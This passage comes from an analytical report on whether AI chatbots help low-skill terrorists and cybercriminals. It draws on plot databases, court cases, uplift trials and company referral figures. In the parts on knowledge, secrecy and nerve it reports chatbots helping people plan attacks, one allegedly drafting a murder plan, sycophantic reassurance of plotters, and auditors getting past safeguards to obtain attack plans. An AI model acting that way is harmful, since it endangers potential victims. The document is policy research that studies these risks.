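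Agents might also take over the tedious work that has kept small criminal operations from growing. Hughes and colleagues call the extreme version the "Stand-Alone Complex", in which one person runs what used to take a whole gang. In their milder scenario, "vibercrime", chatbots bring in more beginners who produce fragile, low-quality tools, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. Up to the end of 2025, they found almost no discussion of agents running servers, managing botnets or moving money, and no market for such services on the forums. They acknowledge that a breakthrough in 2026 could change this.

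The public figures can't yet show whether AI has changed how often low-skill cybercriminals succeed. DSIT's interviews ended in December 2025, the FBI's latest complaints are from 2025, and the newest crime survey estimate stops in September 2025. None of these sources would capture a rise in successful break-ins by beginners during 2026.

AI could also increase cybercrime without making beginners more skilled. From mid-2025, forum users worried increasingly about losing programming work to AI, and some complained that they could no longer find clients. Hughes and colleagues suggest that mass layoffs may turn out to be AI's most important effect on cybercrime, because they could push trained developers into fraud and hacking. There would then be more attackers, and the new ones would be more capable than the existing ones.

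## What do the known AI-assisted plots show?

Cybercriminals who fail with a chatbot's help rarely leave evidence that they used one. Terrorist plots leave more of this evidence, because police usually search the phone and computer of a plotter they arrest or an attacker they identify. Since 2025, enough cases of chatbot use have become known that several organisations have started collecting them.

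### The collections

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* in October 2026. In it, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova report at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. They analyse twelve violent plots in which chatbots supported the plotters, so one presumably happened earlier or elsewhere. They focus on operational use, meaning help with preparing an attack, rather than propaganda. They think AI is quickly becoming a key feature of terrorist activity.

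The newest cases rest on allegations. The ICCT article opens with a teenager whom Montreal police arrested in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that the teenager used AI in the suspected planning, but most details are still secret, and what is known may change before any trial.

Broekaert and Webber (2025) came to a similar view ten months earlier in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, a review for Militant Wire, a publication that follows extremist groups. They describe a notable rise in incidents where extremists used AI to plan, research and prepare attacks. In their database, plotters used it to learn about weapons and avoiding detection, picture the planned attack, and refine tactics through conversation. The database contains only plots in which somebody used AI, so it can show that AI use is spreading but not whether these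 plotters did better than others.

The largest count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online. According to its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the group's tracker holds more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and attacks that killed more than 70 people, though nobody knows how many of them would have died without AI. Unlike ICCT's dataset, the tracker also includes mass violence without a terrorist motive.

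Europol mentions extremists' use of AI for preliminary research into attacks, but gives no count of cases.

### What the records show in individual cases

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, aged 37, detonated a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself dead. Seven people had minor injuries and the hotel suffered little damage. Police found that he had used AI to look up technical and legal information beforehand, according to The Express Tribune's *Generative AI Linked to Vegas Hotel Blast*. The attack succeeded by the weapon measure. It is harder to say whether he reached his goal, because his notes called the act a "wake-up call" and he may have wanted attention more than casualties. He had served two deployments to Afghanistan, so he isn't a good example of what AI does for people without training.

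India's National Investigation Agency filed a charge sheet in May 2026 over a deadly bombing in Delhi in November 2025. According to the CSIS brief *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the main accused reportedly learned about explosives from YouTube and ChatGPT. If that is true, AI played some part in a completed bombing, the type of attack amateurs most often fail to carry out. But a charge sheet is the prosecution's account, and this one doesn't show how much he learned from each source. He also had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, and McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, describes a cell aligned with al-Qaeda. He may therefore have had help that a low-skill actor would lack.

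The best-documented foiled plot predates ChatGPT. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend, and a court later convicted him of treason. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *IRTL Annual Report 2023*, an official review of how Britain's terrorism laws work, discusses the case. Chail didn't need technical help to buy a crossbow. If the chatbot influenced him, it did so by strengthening his resolve, because he could confide in it without it objecting or calling the police. We can't determine from the court record whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

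Two other incidents from 2025 come up often. In May a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed three girls at his school after using AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack. In June police in New York arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks, which he claimed to have "used AI" to help make. Wells (2025), a security consultant who used to head research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, considered these two cases and the Las Vegas explosion in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*. He concluded that none of the three attackers appeared to have gained an ability that would have been hard to get in other ways, and he doubted that at least two of the cases were terrorism.

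Records like these can show that someone used a chatbot, and sometimes roughly what for, but they can't show uplift. The strongest evidence of uplift from a single case would be a plotter who failed at a task without AI and then succeeded at it with AI.

### The Boko Haram interviews

Reports from Nigeria come closer to that evidence. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the Islamist insurgent group Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They told her that both of its main factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and post-mission reviews. Leaders limited access to trusted operators and brought in foreign trainers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). One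 former fighter explained, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

One faction used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. This fits Kenney's point that people get practical skill only by doing. An insurgent army can lose eighteen people in practice and still have eight who have learned the technique, but an accident like that leaves a lone plotter dead or in hospital.

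Boko Haram already has the weapons, money, recruits and space to practise that low-skill plotters lack, so additional knowledge is more useful to it. The interviews are therefore good evidence that terrorists find chatbots worth using, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot would help a teenager in Europe succeed more often. The interviews also rely on the memories of 27 people who have left the group, and don't compare missions planned with and without AI.

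Small Wars Journal dates the interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026. The earlier dates may refer to when the interviewees were still in the group. Either way, much of the AI use they described probably involved weaker models than those available in late 2026.

### How many cases to expect if AI made no difference

People take their ordinary habits into crime. If a share *p* of young adults look things up with a chatbot, about the same share of young plotters will do so, even if the chatbot doesn't help them at all:

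expected AI-assisted plots = number of plots × *p*

Suppose a region has 100 plots every year, and the share that use AI rises from 10% to 50% over three years. A database that records only AI-assisted plots will show a fivefold increase, from 10 to 50. The region will still have 100 plots a year, and if the chatbots are no better than the search engines they replaced, the plots will succeed as often as before. In September 2025, Wells warned that he expected AI to turn up more often in investigations and prosecutions simply because more people were using it.

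By then some AI companies were reporting hundreds of millions of users, with much of the growth among young people. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) describes chatbots as embedded in everyday digital life. Plotters are also getting younger. Cook's *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026) reports that about a third of the people arrested on suspicion of terrorism in the EU in 2025 were under 18. A reasonable guess is therefore that half of potential plotters use chatbots, and the comparison below doesn't depend on the exact figure.

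ICCT's eleven AI-assisted plots, which span 22 months, equal about 5% of a rough total of attacks and plots in the EU and the United States for the same length of time. In 2025 Europol counted 45 attacks in the EU, including foiled and failed ones, and Zoschak and Keneally counted 74 attacks and disrupted plots in the United States. At that rate there would be about 218 in 22 months. Adding Britain and Canada to the total would lower the percentage.

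| Share of plotters who used a chatbot to prepare | Expected AI-assisted plots out of 218 | Share of them that the eleven known plots would represent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 100% |
| 16% | 35 | 31% |
| 50% | 109 | 10% |

If half of young people used chatbots but only 5% of plotters did, chatbot users would be about one nineteenth as likely to plot as non-users. That is hard to believe, so much of the gap must have other causes. Many people who use a chatbot for homework will never ask it about an attack. In the British study reviewed by Binder and Kenyon, 32% of terrorists used the internet to prepare an attack. If chatbots had replaced search engines for half of them, the share using chatbots to prepare would be 16%, as in the middle row.

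Many uses must also go unrecorded. Police can't search the phone of an arsonist they never caught, and they often don't disclose what they do find. A July 2026 analysis by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, examined a growing cluster of violent incidents in which existing counter-terrorism monitoring could almost never detect the AI use.

The eleven plots are thus fewer than we would expect if AI had no effect, and the shortfall is probably due to missing information. The count can't show whether AI has increased the number of plots. To find out, researchers would need to know which plotters in a sample had used a chatbot and which had not. If 70% had, compared with 50% of people of the same age and background, then chatbot users would be about 2.3 times as likely to plot as non-users. Even then, AI might not be the cause, since people who spend most of their time online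 are more likely both to use chatbots and to come across violent communities.

### What would count as evidence of an effect

If chatbots make attacks seem possible to people who had only talked about violence, as the internet may have done before, one sign would be an increase in all plots, with or without AI. So far the European figures don't show it. The number of attacks reported in the EU fell in 2025, although terrorism arrests rose from 449 to 486, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports by counter-terrorism and intelligence services in 23 EU countries and found that national threat assessments were broadly stable. But most of those reports came out in 2025, too early to cover many of the known cases. And with about 45 attacks a year, chance alone can move the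 total by a dozen in either direction, so AI could have added five or ten attacks without anyone noticing.

A higher success rate would be more direct evidence, but twelve plots are too few to measure one. In PIRUS-Plots, plotters who set out to hurt people used a weapon about 35% of the time. At that rate, plotters would use a weapon in about four of twelve plots, and in eight or more about one time in forty by chance alone. Any number below eight would be compatible with AI having no effect, but even if AI raised the rate to 50%, the number would usually be only about six.

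The known cases are also a biased sample. After an attack, police and journalists go through everything the attacker did, so AI use is more likely to be discovered than in a plot that ended with a quiet arrest. In all three of Wells's cases, the attacker had used a weapon. Plots in which the chats themselves led to an arrest bias the sample in the other direction, because they enter the record as both AI-assisted and foiled. People who turn to a chatbot may also be less capable to begin with, as people who learned from the internet probably were.

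The clearest sign of AI's effect might be a change in the type of attack. If amateurs began to attempt and complete attacks that previously required training, a rise in ordinary chatbot use could hardly explain it. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS, so a shift to something else should stand out. Most attacks and plots in the EU in 2025 still involved lone actors or small groups using simple methods. Juelich found that Boko Haram's use of AI was conventional too, although some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a future event and makes nine predictions about how it may happen.

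Bombings fail much more often than shootings or stabbings, so if chatbots led knife attackers to try building bombs, the overall success rate could fall even if AI made each bomber slightly more competent. Researchers would therefore have to compare plots of the same type, as Jensen and colleagues did in their regression, but splitting twelve cases by type would leave only three or four in each group.

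### How fast are terrorists adopting AI?

Tech Against Terrorism and Militant Wire see 2025 as the start of a new phase. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person can eventually find most of the information without AI. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), he argues that AI makes this faster and easier, and that a chatbot, unlike a manual, can coach. If he is right, knowing what plotters could have found elsewhere doesn't show how much AI helped them. An amateur with a manual often fails because he misunderstands it or can't tell what went wrong, and a coach could help with both. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests of 27 AI models, around a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The tests didn't measure how much a real plotter could do with that help.

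Wells described terrorists' adoption of AI as slow and mostly experimental. Islamic State's Afghan branch used an AI-generated newsreader in 2024, but this didn't become a regular practice. From January to May 2025, only about 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities contained AI-generated content. He said organised criminals had adopted AI faster, for fraud and sexual abuse imagery. He suggested terrorists have been slower partly because those in the countries with the most terrorism may find their existing methods good enough.

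Juelich's interviews are strong evidence against that suggestion, at least for Boko Haram, one of the world's most active groups. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), she argues that Boko Haram is only the start. Another armed group may already be further along. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a weapons-development cell had misused its AI. An article listed among GNET's *Posts tagged with ‘Artificial Intelligence’* links the case to missile development and to the Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen. Wells wrote a year before that disclosure, and his account of how quickly organised groups would take up AI now looks out of date.

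His judgement that AI had made little difference to what attackers could do has held up better for low-skill actors. CSIS largely agrees in its 2026 brief, which forecasts a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors. It argues that terrorists prefer cheap and reliable methods because a failed experiment can kill them or destroy their organisation. It also lists stress, inexperience, careless security and bad logistics among the reasons attacks collapse, and AI can't remove those. In PIRUS-Plots, preventing every recorded failure through error would have raised the weapon-use rate by only about eight percentage points.

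That calculation assumes that the plotters and their plans stay the same, but part of the argument for a new phase is that AI will change both. Emily Klein, who works for Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence of AI creating more terrorists. But she thinks it can shorten someone's path to violence by validating their grievances long before they start to research an attack. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, notes that lone attackers who once relied on a planner in a conflict zone for advice and motivation have partly moved to chatbots. Relying on a human planner was also risky, because the planner might be an informant or under surveillance. Dass nevertheless expects only that more attacks will involve AI, not that there will be many more attacks or that more will succeed.

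Much of the disagreement therefore arises because people are considering different actors and different effects. Evidence of rapid adoption comes mainly from armed groups, while evidence of small effects comes mainly from individuals in Europe and North America, most of whom used chatbots from 2025 or earlier. Today's AI systems are considerably more capable, and the published cases are too recent and too few to show what amateurs can do with them.

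## Which obstacles to a violent attack does AI lower?

Counting AI-assisted plots can't show whether AI makes attackers more capable, because nobody knows how the same people would have done without it. Researchers can measure the difference in an experiment by giving AI to only half of a group. They can't do this with terrorists, but several teams have tested other people on technical work that resembles parts of an attack. Those studies mostly concern knowledge, one of the five bottlenecks. The evidence on materials, coordination, secrecy and nerve is much more limited, and comes from criminal cases, company figures and the older plot data.

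### Knowledge and practical skill

A chatbot can coach its user, which a manual can't do. If Kenney is right that amateurs fail because they lack practical skill, AI helps them most when its coaching gives them some of that skill, and much less when it only makes the instructions clearer.

The first controlled studies, published in 2024, tested only planning on paper. RAND, an American policy research organisation, had 36 people plan a biological attack as an exercise, some with only the internet and others with one of two chatbots as well. Plans made with one chatbot scored slightly lower than those made without AI, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but chance could explain both differences. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, comparing people who had GPT-4 with people who had only the internet. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers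 by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but chance could explain those gains too. Today's models are far stronger, so both studies are now mostly of historical interest.

More recent computer-based tests show large gains. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (margin of error 2.6 to 6.9 times). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. AI alone often scored higher than novices using it, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

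By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It was less clear whether that knowledge would help anyone with physical work, since earlier hands-on studies of novices had ten participants or fewer.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access, as well as the internet, to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core of the trial. The researchers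 told them the goals but not the methods. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Finished the core task that most people managed | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Forecast for all three core tasks, by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |

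Four people finished the core tasks with AI and five finished without it. With so few finishers, the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. The forecasters greatly overestimated how well both groups would do, and they expected AI to more than double the success rate.

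When the researchers combined results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 26% less likely to 2.6 times as likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

AI helped more clearly with the early stages. People with AI were more likely to start a task, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On the core task that most people managed, those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. This suggests that AI can get more people started without getting many more to the end. A would-be attacker who gets further before failing has more chances to be noticed, but someone who would have given up in the first week might now keep going until they succeed.

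Some of the results fit Kenney's distinction between written knowledge and practical skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements. The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't recognise. Participants who used AI more heavily did no better on the one task where the researchers could test this, so lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the result.

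The conditions were much easier than those a low-skill attacker faces. Participants had a working laboratory, free supplies, pay and no reason to hide. They could try again as often as they liked, whereas an attacker's failed attempt can cause an injury or bring the police. Half were studying or had studied biology or a related field, so some knew more than a typical amateur. Even so, about 94% didn't finish.

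In other ways, the trial may understate what AI can do. Participants had eight weeks and could work on the tasks only during four-hour sessions, while the jihadist plots Kaplan studied lasted about nine months on average. The models were also more than a year behind those available in December 2026. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay from the AI policy research centre GovAI, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. It recommends running one about every six months, which would at least show whether the effect grows as models improve.

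People with training may gain more than beginners. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully workable. Experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. If this pattern holds, AI will for some time be more useful to trained people with violent intent than to the low-skill actors who make up most cases in plot datasets.

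These results have little bearing on knife attacks or shootings, which require little technical knowledge. AI could matter more for bombings and other complicated attacks, but a biology trial provides only indirect evidence about those.

The trial also switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The public versions of the same models would have helped less, if their safeguards worked. But safeguards are uneven. US government auditors created viable attack plans on common AI platforms in a covert test described in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026. In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less practical information about weapons to users the company believes are under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent. That could matter, since so many terrorism suspects in the EU are now minors. But according to Rijo's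 *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the company hasn't committed to publishing how often its software guesses a user's age wrongly.

### Materials

AI can explain what a plan requires, but it can't supply the weapons or materials. Many governments restrict firearms and dangerous chemicals through licences, background checks, age limits and rules requiring sellers to report suspicious purchases. These checks apply to the buyer, whose age, criminal record and identity papers stay the same even if AI gives advice or fills in the order form.

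The Active Site trial provides a small piece of evidence on whether AI helps novices identify the materials they need. Participants had to choose from a long inventory that included irrelevant items. Those with AI made their first requests sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. The trial did not test whether AI helps novices buy materials or set up a laboratory, because Hong and colleagues deliberately left out those steps and provided everything in the inventory free and on site.

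A case from Florida shows that a person who claims to have weapons may not have them. In the spring of 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. He said he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, a report by 박 (2026) on the South Korean news site iNews24. His lawyer later said that he owned no guns.

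Better planning could still matter in three situations. An attacker with little money might waste less of it. One with an unrealistic plan might realise this earlier and switch to an attack that needs only what they already own, which in the United States often includes a gun. An attacker might also use AI to raise money through online fraud, although most beginners in cybercrime seem to earn very little. Nobody has measured any of these effects.

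The total effect on recorded plots would probably be small, because most violent plotters in PIRUS-Plots had already acquired the weapon they needed. But if many other people give up unnoticed because they can't get a weapon, better advice could help some of them find an easier alternative.

### Coordination

An accomplice can contribute knowledge, labour, money, a weapon or encouragement. AI can supply much of the knowledge and do some of the paperwork, such as drafting a plan, translating a document or writing propaganda. It can't drive a car, keep watch or carry a second weapon, so an attack that needs several people in different places still requires accomplices.

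Armed groups that use AI have kept their human specialists. Boko Haram, for example, still relied on trusted operators and foreign trainers. For a large organisation, AI seems to have been one more tool for people already working together. It could more plausibly replace human help for someone who has no organisation, such as the lone attackers Dass described, who once relied on a remote planner.

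For such a person, the main benefit of using AI in place of an accomplice could be avoiding the police. In PIRUS-Plots, informants or undercover agents helped foil 316 of the 1,201 plots, and plotters who tried to recruit others seldom got as far as using a weapon. A plotter who gets advice from a chatbot doesn't have to ask a stranger online, who may work for the FBI.

This effect could be about as large as that of better technical advice. Suppose a quarter of the 316 plotters had confided in a chatbot, never met the informant, and then used a weapon as often as the plotters in the other 885 cases. The overall rate of weapon use would rise from 42.8% to about 47%. The rise would be similar if AI had prevented half of the recorded failures through error. But the first estimate is probably too high, because some of the 316 had no weapon until an undercover officer offered one and might never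 have found one alone.

People also recruit accomplices for companionship, and the clique findings suggest that companionship is part of what gets them to act. Someone who replaces friends with a chatbot may have fewer people who could betray the plan, but also fewer urging it on. Nobody has compared plotters who turned to AI instead of accomplices with similar plotters who didn't, so it's unclear which effect matters more. Even if AI didn't change the outcome of any plot, a shift from groups to individuals would lead police to rely less on informants and more on relatives, colleagues and technology companies to find plotters.

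### Secrecy

AI can make a plot harder to notice. Someone who would once have posted questions on a forum, bought a manual or visited an experienced militant can do the same research alone at home. Some extremists have asked chatbots how to avoid detection. When someone runs a model on their own computer, no company monitors the conversation.

Most people, however, use commercial services, which keep records. Police can find the chats on a phone after an arrest or get them from the company with a legal request. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in response to 62. In the first half of 2026 it received 146, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and emergency requests rose from 10 to 28. These totals cover every kind of crime, and some of the increase may reflect more users or more detectives thinking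 to ask.

Companies also report some users themselves. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles violent conversations. According to Rijo's summary, software flags them and trained staff read the flagged ones in context. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The user doesn't have to name a target, a method and a date. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots.

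Like the FBI's 640 disruptions, that figure doesn't show how many of the people were preparing an attack. OpenAI gave no total for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. It also didn't say how many conversations staff read and decided not to report. With hundreds of millions of users, 200 referrals in a quarter amount to at most about one per million. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, but Rijo notes it hasn't committed to including referral counts by country.

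The publicly known cases involve three countries. Most are threats by one person against people they know, or threats with no evidence of preparation.

- In Florida, OpenAI reported the analyst who had threatened his former girlfriend to the FBI, which passed the chats to the local sheriff's office about six days before his arrest. Detectives compared them with text messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty, and a judge gave him eight years' probation.
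- In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. After 54 days the authorities let him go, on condition that he wear an electronic tag and stay away from the boy. His lawyer disputes the accusation and objects that investigators saw only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.
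- In Australia, police arrested a 29-year-old man in October 2026 who had allegedly told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that he would shoot children at a childcare centre near his home in Sydney. Interpol had flagged the chats, as Singh (2026), in *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans*, reports, without explaining how it learned of them. His lawyer called the messages a stress-induced outburst after he had tried to use the chatbot to treat an ear infection.

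Prosecutors in Sydney told the court that releasing the man could be "catastrophic", but he was charged with using a communications service to menace, harass or offend, which doesn't require proof that he was preparing anything. Unless he took a practical step towards an attack, the case would be a vague threat rather than a plot. If researchers count such arrests as foiled plots, the recorded number of AI-assisted plots will rise and their success rate will fall, even if attackers behave as before.

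Chats are a new kind of leakage, and perhaps a common one, because people may tell a chatbot things that they would hide from a friend. In the Florida case, the man told ChatGPT that his former girlfriend didn't know about the threats. Software can also check every conversation on a service, whereas people who notice a warning often don't report it. But a friend knows whether a person has a gun, has lost a job or tends to talk wildly, while a company reviewer usually has only the text.

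Reviewers who try to report fewer harmless users will also miss more plotters, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100,000 users in a year write something alarming, and 100 of them would go on to take a step toward an attack. If reviewers report 80 of the plotters and 2% of the harmless users, they will send the police 2,078 names, of which about one in 26 is a real plotter. If they apply a stricter standard and report only 40 of the plotters and 0.1% of the harmless users, more than a quarter of the names will be real plotters, but they will fail to report 60 plotters whose messages they saw. Companies don't publish the numbers that would show how they balance these two errors.

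Monitoring may also change what people are willing to type. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on the Florida case from a Chinese technology site, warns that users who fear surveillance may censor themselves, so that people who need help stay hidden. A careful plotter could also say less, or move to a private model. If so, referrals will mostly catch impulsive or careless people, as ordinary police work already tends to do. Many low-skill attackers are both, so referrals are more useful against them than against a trained group.

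Secrecy is therefore the obstacle that AI is most likely to make harder for the plotter. How much harder depends on which service they choose, whether the company checks conversations, and how quickly the police respond. A company's report also gives police less to work with than an informant does, because the company can pass on only what the user has already chosen to write and can't steer the conversation as an informant like the one in the Fort Dix case can.

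### Nerve

A person who is unsure about an attack may look for reassurance. A human confidant might object, become frightened or call the police. A chatbot that agrees with whatever the user writes offers company at any hour without that risk. Chail, the Windsor Castle intruder, is the clearest known example of a plotter who received this kind of support.

A more recent lawsuit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, goes further. It alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. These are one side's claims, and the case involves a family rather than terrorism. But people who study extremism also worry that a chatbot could first confirm a grievance and later give practical help.

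Chatbots can also discourage violence, but how often they do varies greatly by product. In a test of ten chatbots in late 2025, researchers posed as people planning attacks. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the chatbots discouraged violence in 12% of their responses on average, and Claude did so in 76%. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine averaged only about 5%.

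The researchers were playing roles, so the test measured what the chatbots wrote but not how it would affect real users. They might ignore an objection, argue with it or open a different chatbot. A few might stop, but someone whom a chatbot talks out of an attack will probably never appear in a court file or a dataset, while someone it encourages may appear in the news. The known cases will therefore overstate how much AI emboldens people, by an amount that can't be estimated from those cases alone.

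From late 2026, ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). This should stop these users from getting reassurance, at least from ChatGPT. But a chat may end before the user has written enough for a reviewer to recognise a credible threat. An isolated user who treats the chatbot as a friend might take this as another rejection, or might calm down.

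AI could affect nerve less directly, by making an attack seem achievable. In the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. If people with violent intent are similar, AI's reputation may persuade some of them to start, and using it may then disappoint them. In that case, there would be more attempts and a larger share would fail.

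The trial can't show whether violent people respond as paid volunteers do. But it suggests looking for AI's effect on nerve among people who take a first step toward an attack, as well as among those who complete one. Police and researchers record very little about people who take a first step and give up.

### The five bottlenecks compared

In the table, "lowers" means AI makes an obstacle easier for a low-skill attacker to get past, and "raises" means AI makes it harder.

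| Bottleneck | Direction of AI's effect | Strength of evidence | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and practical skill | Lowers it for planning and for getting started; no clear effect yet on finishing difficult practical work | Moderate: randomised trials, but in biology and with models from 2025 | Whether newer models help novices finish |
| Materials | Probably little change | Weak: plot records, and one trial that supplied the materials | How many people give up because they can't get a weapon |
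| Coordination | Lowers the need for advisers and exposure to informants; little change in the need for extra people | Weak: plot data, interviews and expert opinion | Whether plotters who use chatbots avoid contact with informants |
| Secrecy | Raises it on monitored services; may lower it on private models | Weak to moderate: individual arrests and company totals without outcomes | How many real plotters companies see, report and miss |
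| Nerve | Could go either way, depending on the chatbot and the user | Weak: a few cases and one test with invented users | Whether a chatbot's response changes what a person does |

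## How are these rates turned into forecasts of AI's effect?

To estimate how many more attacks to expect with AI, analysts put a rate on each step between intent and harm, multiply the rates, and then change the ones they think AI affects. For shootings and bombings in the United States, they can take the rates from hundreds of past cases. For attacks that nobody has carried out, they have to use rates from other kinds of events, and the forecast depends heavily on which ones they choose.

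### Conventional mass-casualty plots

Police stopped about 64 of every 100 mass-casualty plots in PIRUS-Plots, and another eight failed, which left 28 that ended with a weapon used. Weapon use is therefore the product of two rates:

share of plots that end in weapon use = share that police don't stop × share of those that avoid failure

The share of plots that end in weapon use is 36% × 77%, or 28%. If AI gave such good advice that no plotter made a mistake or ended up with a faulty weapon, the 77% would become 100%, and 36 plots in every 100 would end in weapon use. Perfect technical help would therefore add at most eight attacks per 100 plots, provided the number and kinds of plots and the work of the police stayed the same.

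Changes in detection could matter as much or more. If attackers made no errors, every plot that police missed would end in weapon use, so foiling eight more plots per 100 would cancel the entire increase in attacks, and foiling eight fewer would double it. At the present error rate, every four extra plots that police foil prevent about three attacks. The table applies these calculations to the 674 mass-casualty plots that Jensen and colleagues recorded over 32 years, or about 21 a year.

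| Change | Attacks with a weapon, per 100 plots recorded now | Attacks with a weapon, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 5.9 |
| Half of all errors disappear | 32 | 6.7 |
| All errors disappear | 36 | 7.6 |
| Police foil 10 fewer plots per 100 | 36 | 7.5 |
| Police foil 10 more plots per 100 | 20 | 4.3 |
| All errors disappear and police foil 10 more per 100 | 26 | 5.5 |
| 30% more people start a plot | 36 | 7.6 |

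AI could change the detection rate or the number of plots without teaching anyone a skill. It could make detection harder, because chatbots can keep plotters away from informants, or easier, because chatbots leave records that companies report. A 30% increase in plots, about six more a year, would do as much damage as perfect advice.

The calculation leaves out how much harm each attack does. Only nine of the 28 attackers who used a weapon killed or injured four or more people. If better planning helped a quarter of the other 19 to do so, the number would rise from nine to about 14, a bigger proportional change than any in the table. Nobody has measured whether AI has this effect.

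The violent attacks in PIRUS-Plots killed 573 people, about 18 a year. These figures exclude attackers who radicalised abroad, including the September 11 hijackers. If removing all errors produced 30% more attacks, each as deadly as the past average, about five more people would die each year. Forecasters who worry about AI and catastrophe have therefore focused on much rarer attacks that could kill far more people.

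### A model of lone-actor epidemics

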